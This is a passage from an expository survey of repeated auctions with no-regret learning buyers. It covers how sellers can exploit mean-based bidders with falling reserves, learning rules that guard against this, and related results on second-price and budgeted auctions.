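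In the three-value example, the reserve is 1/2 for the first third of the rounds and 1/4 afterwards. Buyers respond as follows.

- With value 1/4, they bid 1/4 and win in the last two-thirds of the rounds. They contribute 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 to average revenue.
- With value 1/2, they bid 1/2 until a bid of 1/4 starts to win and then switch. They pay 1/3 on average and contribute 1/12. At first they gain nothing by winning, so the seller may need a tiny discount to keep them bidding.
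- With value 1, they bid 1/2 throughout and contribute 1/8. Bidding 1/4 would earn more per round once it wins, but because it starts late its total catches up only in the last round.

Revenue is 7/24, or about 0.292. Buyers with values of 1/2 and 1 both win every time, but those with value 1/2 pay 1/3 on average and those with value 1 pay 1/2. If buyers could report any value and get the outcome meant for it, a buyer with value 1 would report 1/2 and save 1/6. Such buyers appear a quarter of the time, so the seller gains 1/24 because they don't do this, which accounts for all of the excess over the classical revenue of 1/4.

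Braverman and colleagues express the limit on such gains as a linear program. Let xᵢ be how often a buyer with value vᵢ gets the item, and uᵢ their average surplus. For every lower value vⱼ, a truthful mechanism must satisfy

uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ)xⱼ + uⱼ,

while a no-regret buyer who never overbids guarantees only

uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ)xⱼ.

The weaker condition holds because the buyer must do at least as well as if they always bid vⱼ, which would win at least xⱼ of the time at a price of at most vⱼ. In the example, the maximum revenue under this condition is 7/24, so the falling reserve is the best the seller can do.

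A seller facing the uniform buyer earns about 0.287 with a reserve that starts at 0.65 and falls to 1/3 over the first 48 percent of the rounds.

| Sale to the uniform buyer | Mean-based buyer's behaviour | Revenue | Buyer's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Buys when the value is above 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| First-price auction, reserve falling from 0.65 to 1/3 | Never overbids | 0.287 | 0.116 |
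| Free for 37% of rounds, then a price of 1 | Overbids | 0.368 | 0.068 |
| Many phases with overlapping options | Overbids | Close to 0.5 | Close to 0 |

The gain from a falling reserve can be much larger for other priors. Suppose the chance that the value exceeds v is 1/v, up to a maximum of H, so that every fixed price earns the same expected revenue. As H grows, the seller's revenue from a falling reserve grows in proportion to ln ln H, so it can exceed the classical revenue by any factor. The full surplus grows in proportion to ln H, so the seller collects a shrinking share of it.

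Cai and colleagues studied several buyers who never overbid. They found that extending the single-buyer linear program to this case gives only an upper limit on revenue, and that a first-price auction with falling reserve prices doesn't always earn the most revenue.

### Learning rules that protect the buyer

When the item was free and then cost 1, a buyer with value 1/2 ended with no net gain. They would have gained T/6 by copying what they did when their value was 1/4, which was to stop buying after 2T/3 rounds. Braverman and colleagues use this to design a better learning rule. In addition to the ordinary bids, the algorithm includes "act as if my value were 1/4" as an option and tracks its total payoff. The buyer then has no regret about failing to imitate any lower value. Average payments and chances of winning therefore satisfy the constraints of a truthful mechanism, so the seller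 can't earn more than the classical revenue. A similar rule protects several buyers at once.

Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, showed that a much simpler method also works. The buyer has a strategy that sets a bid for each possible value, with higher values bidding at least as much as lower ones. The buyer adjusts the whole strategy by gradient ascent, taking small steps in whichever direction raises the payoff fastest. This was the first algorithm with both the lowest possible regret and protection against a seller who manipulates prices.

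Two papers show that the protection doesn't depend on gradient ascent. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies one buyer in first-price auctions. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) covers several buyers and lets the seller change the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a buyer who bids zero pays nothing.

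The argument for one buyer is short. Describe the buyer's strategy by how often they make each bid. Suppose that in some round the strategy beats the reserve whenever the value is above w. Making a winning bid b slightly more often means also buying when the value is just below w, so the marginal payoff of b is w − b. The marginal payoff of a losing bid is zero. Now let a standard no-regret algorithm learn from these marginal payoffs. Weighted by how often the buyer makes each bid, they add up to

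w × (chance of winning) − (average payment).

The first term is what a posted price of w would earn, and the second is the seller's actual revenue. Always bidding zero has a marginal payoff of at least zero, so a no-regret algorithm keeps the sum over all rounds from falling far below zero. The seller's total revenue therefore exceeds what a series of posted prices would earn by at most the algorithm's regret, and no posted price earns more than the classical one.

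For example, suppose a seller has led the uniform buyer to bid 0.5 whenever their value is above 0.4. Revenue is 0.30, while a posted price of 0.4 would earn 0.24. The marginal payoff of the 0.5 bid is −0.1, so the algorithm makes that bid less often. An algorithm with low ordinary regret may not make this correction. Cai, Luo and colleagues construct a case in which the buyer does better than every fixed strategy, yet the seller still beats the classical revenue by a constant amount per round.

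With K possible bids, multiplicative weights used in this way keeps both the buyer's regret and the seller's extra revenue to the order of √(T log K) over T rounds. The buyer must know the distribution of their own values to calculate w. If they don't, they can estimate it from past values, and Cai, Luo and colleagues show that the protection still holds if the buyer deliberately errs on the low side.

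### Learners in second-price auctions

Buyers' learning can also reduce the seller's revenue, even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated repeated second-price auctions between two bidders who used multiplicative weights and had fixed values of 1 and 0.5. The winner paid about 0.27 on average, compared with 0.5 if both had bid truthfully.

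The stronger bidder soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins almost every time. From then on, the weaker bidder earns nothing from any bid up to 0.5, so experience gives them no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1. Their bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5, and the seller collects the amount of the weaker bidder's bid.

This also gives people a reason to lie to their own bidding software. Suppose a bidder with value 0.4 faces a rival with value 0.5 in a second-price auction. If the bidder reports 0.4, the software always loses. If the bidder reports 1, the software learns to win every time at an average price of about 0.27, for a profit of 0.13 per round. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based bidders settle into a stable pattern in a first-price auction, the stronger one wins and pays about the weaker one's value. The bidder who reports 1 would then pay the seller about 0.5, more than the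 bidder's value, and bidders have no reason to misreport.

*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that mean-based bidders do learn to bid truthfully in second-price auctions if their values are redrawn every round and they start by exploring. In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) conclude that the outcome depends on whether the ranking of the bidders changes. When it doesn't, learning speeds also matter. With multiplicative weights, the weaker bidder never learns to bid truthfully if the stronger one learns at least as fast, but does in many auctions, including the second-price auction, if the weaker one learns faster.

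Aggarwal and colleagues suggest adding a little randomness so that every bid matters. For example, in 2 percent of rounds the seller could pick one bidder at random and offer them the item at a random price between 0 and 1, selling if their bid is higher. A bidder with value 0.5 would then earn 0.0008 more per round by bidding 0.5 than by bidding 0.1. Over a million rounds this adds up to 800, enough for a mean-based algorithm to favor the higher bid if its learning rate isn't too low. If two bidders have values of 1 and 0.5 and bid truthfully, the random offers cost the seller only about 0.004 per round.

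More randomness in the auction speeds up learning but loses the seller more revenue once everyone is truthful. If the seller has to use the same auction for all T rounds, its smallest possible total loss, compared with selling to rational bidders, is on the order of T^(3/4). If it can switch once, from a random auction to a second-price auction, the loss falls to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the average loss per round is 0.03 without the switch and 0.001 with it. The seller must fix the time of the switch in advance so that bidders can't influence it.

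### Opponents who know the algorithm

A seller can take a constant amount per round from a careless learner because trade creates a surplus. A no-regret learner is better protected in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies such games when the learner uses an algorithm from a family that includes multiplicative weights, and the opponent knows the payoffs and the learner's exact update rule.

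If the opponent plays one fixed strategy, its extra gain is proportional to the number of inferior actions the learner has to rule out, divided by the learning rate. If it alternates between strategies to keep the learner switching, its extra gain is proportional to the learning rate times the number of rounds, T. Faster learning therefore reduces the first gain but increases the second. A learner does best with a rate of about 1/√T, which limits the opponent's extra gain to roughly √T. Over a million rounds, that is about 1,000 units, or 0.001 per round, ignoring constants.

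Advertisers also have budgets, so spending in one round leaves less for later rounds. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) study repeated second-price auctions between two bidders with budgets, where a rival bidder, rather than the seller, tries to exploit the learner. The learner uses pacing, a common method on large advertising platforms. It bids a multiple of its value, lowering the multiple after overspending and raising it after underspending.

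The benchmark for the rival's gain is what it could earn by committing to a plan and letting the learner respond optimally. A rival with a budget may do best with a two-stage plan, spending heavily in one stage and lightly in the other. Even a rival who can predict every change in the learner's multiple gains at most about T^(2/3) more than this benchmark. This bound requires that the learner's positive values are never tiny compared with the rival's. Otherwise, the rival could profit more while the learner adjusts.

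### How much must the seller know?

The table shows what each result assumes the exploiting side knows about the learning algorithm.

| Result | Who may exploit the learner | What they know about the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Braverman and colleagues, full surplus | Seller | It is mean-based and considers overbidding |
| Braverman and colleagues, falling reserves | Seller, who also knows the prior | It is mean-based and never overbids |
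| Cai and colleagues, several buyers | Seller, who knows the prior | Every buyer's is mean-based and considers overbidding |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Nobody; the seller wants truthful bids | It is mean-based, has no regret and never overbids |
| Zhao | Seller | Everything, but this doesn't help |
| Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | Opponent in a zero-sum game | The exact update rule |
| Fikioris and colleagues | Rival bidder | The exact update rule, but this helps very little |

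Platforms that sell advertising often supply the bidding software as well as running the auction, so they may know much more about a buyer's algorithm than that it is mean-based. Kolumbus and Nisan expect other companies to offer better software if the platform's version favours the auctioneer. But advertisers would have to notice the difference, and in the examples above a buyer who checked only their regret would find nothing wrong.

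Some sellers can't tell whether a buyer is learning. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2018) presents one mechanism for buyers who think only about the current round, buyers who plan ahead, and two kinds of learner. Ordinary no-regret learners estimate what another bid would have earned by assuming past prices would have been the same. More sophisticated learners account for how the seller would have responded to that bid.

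The seller can tune the mechanism to collect a share 1 − ε of the full surplus from sophisticated learners, but the mechanism then guarantees only ε/(1 + ε) of the classical revenue from ordinary ones. If the buyer's value is uniform on [0, 1] and ε = 0.2, the guaranteed revenue is 0.40 from a sophisticated learner and 0.042 from an ordinary one. A fixed price of 1/2 earns 0.25 from either.
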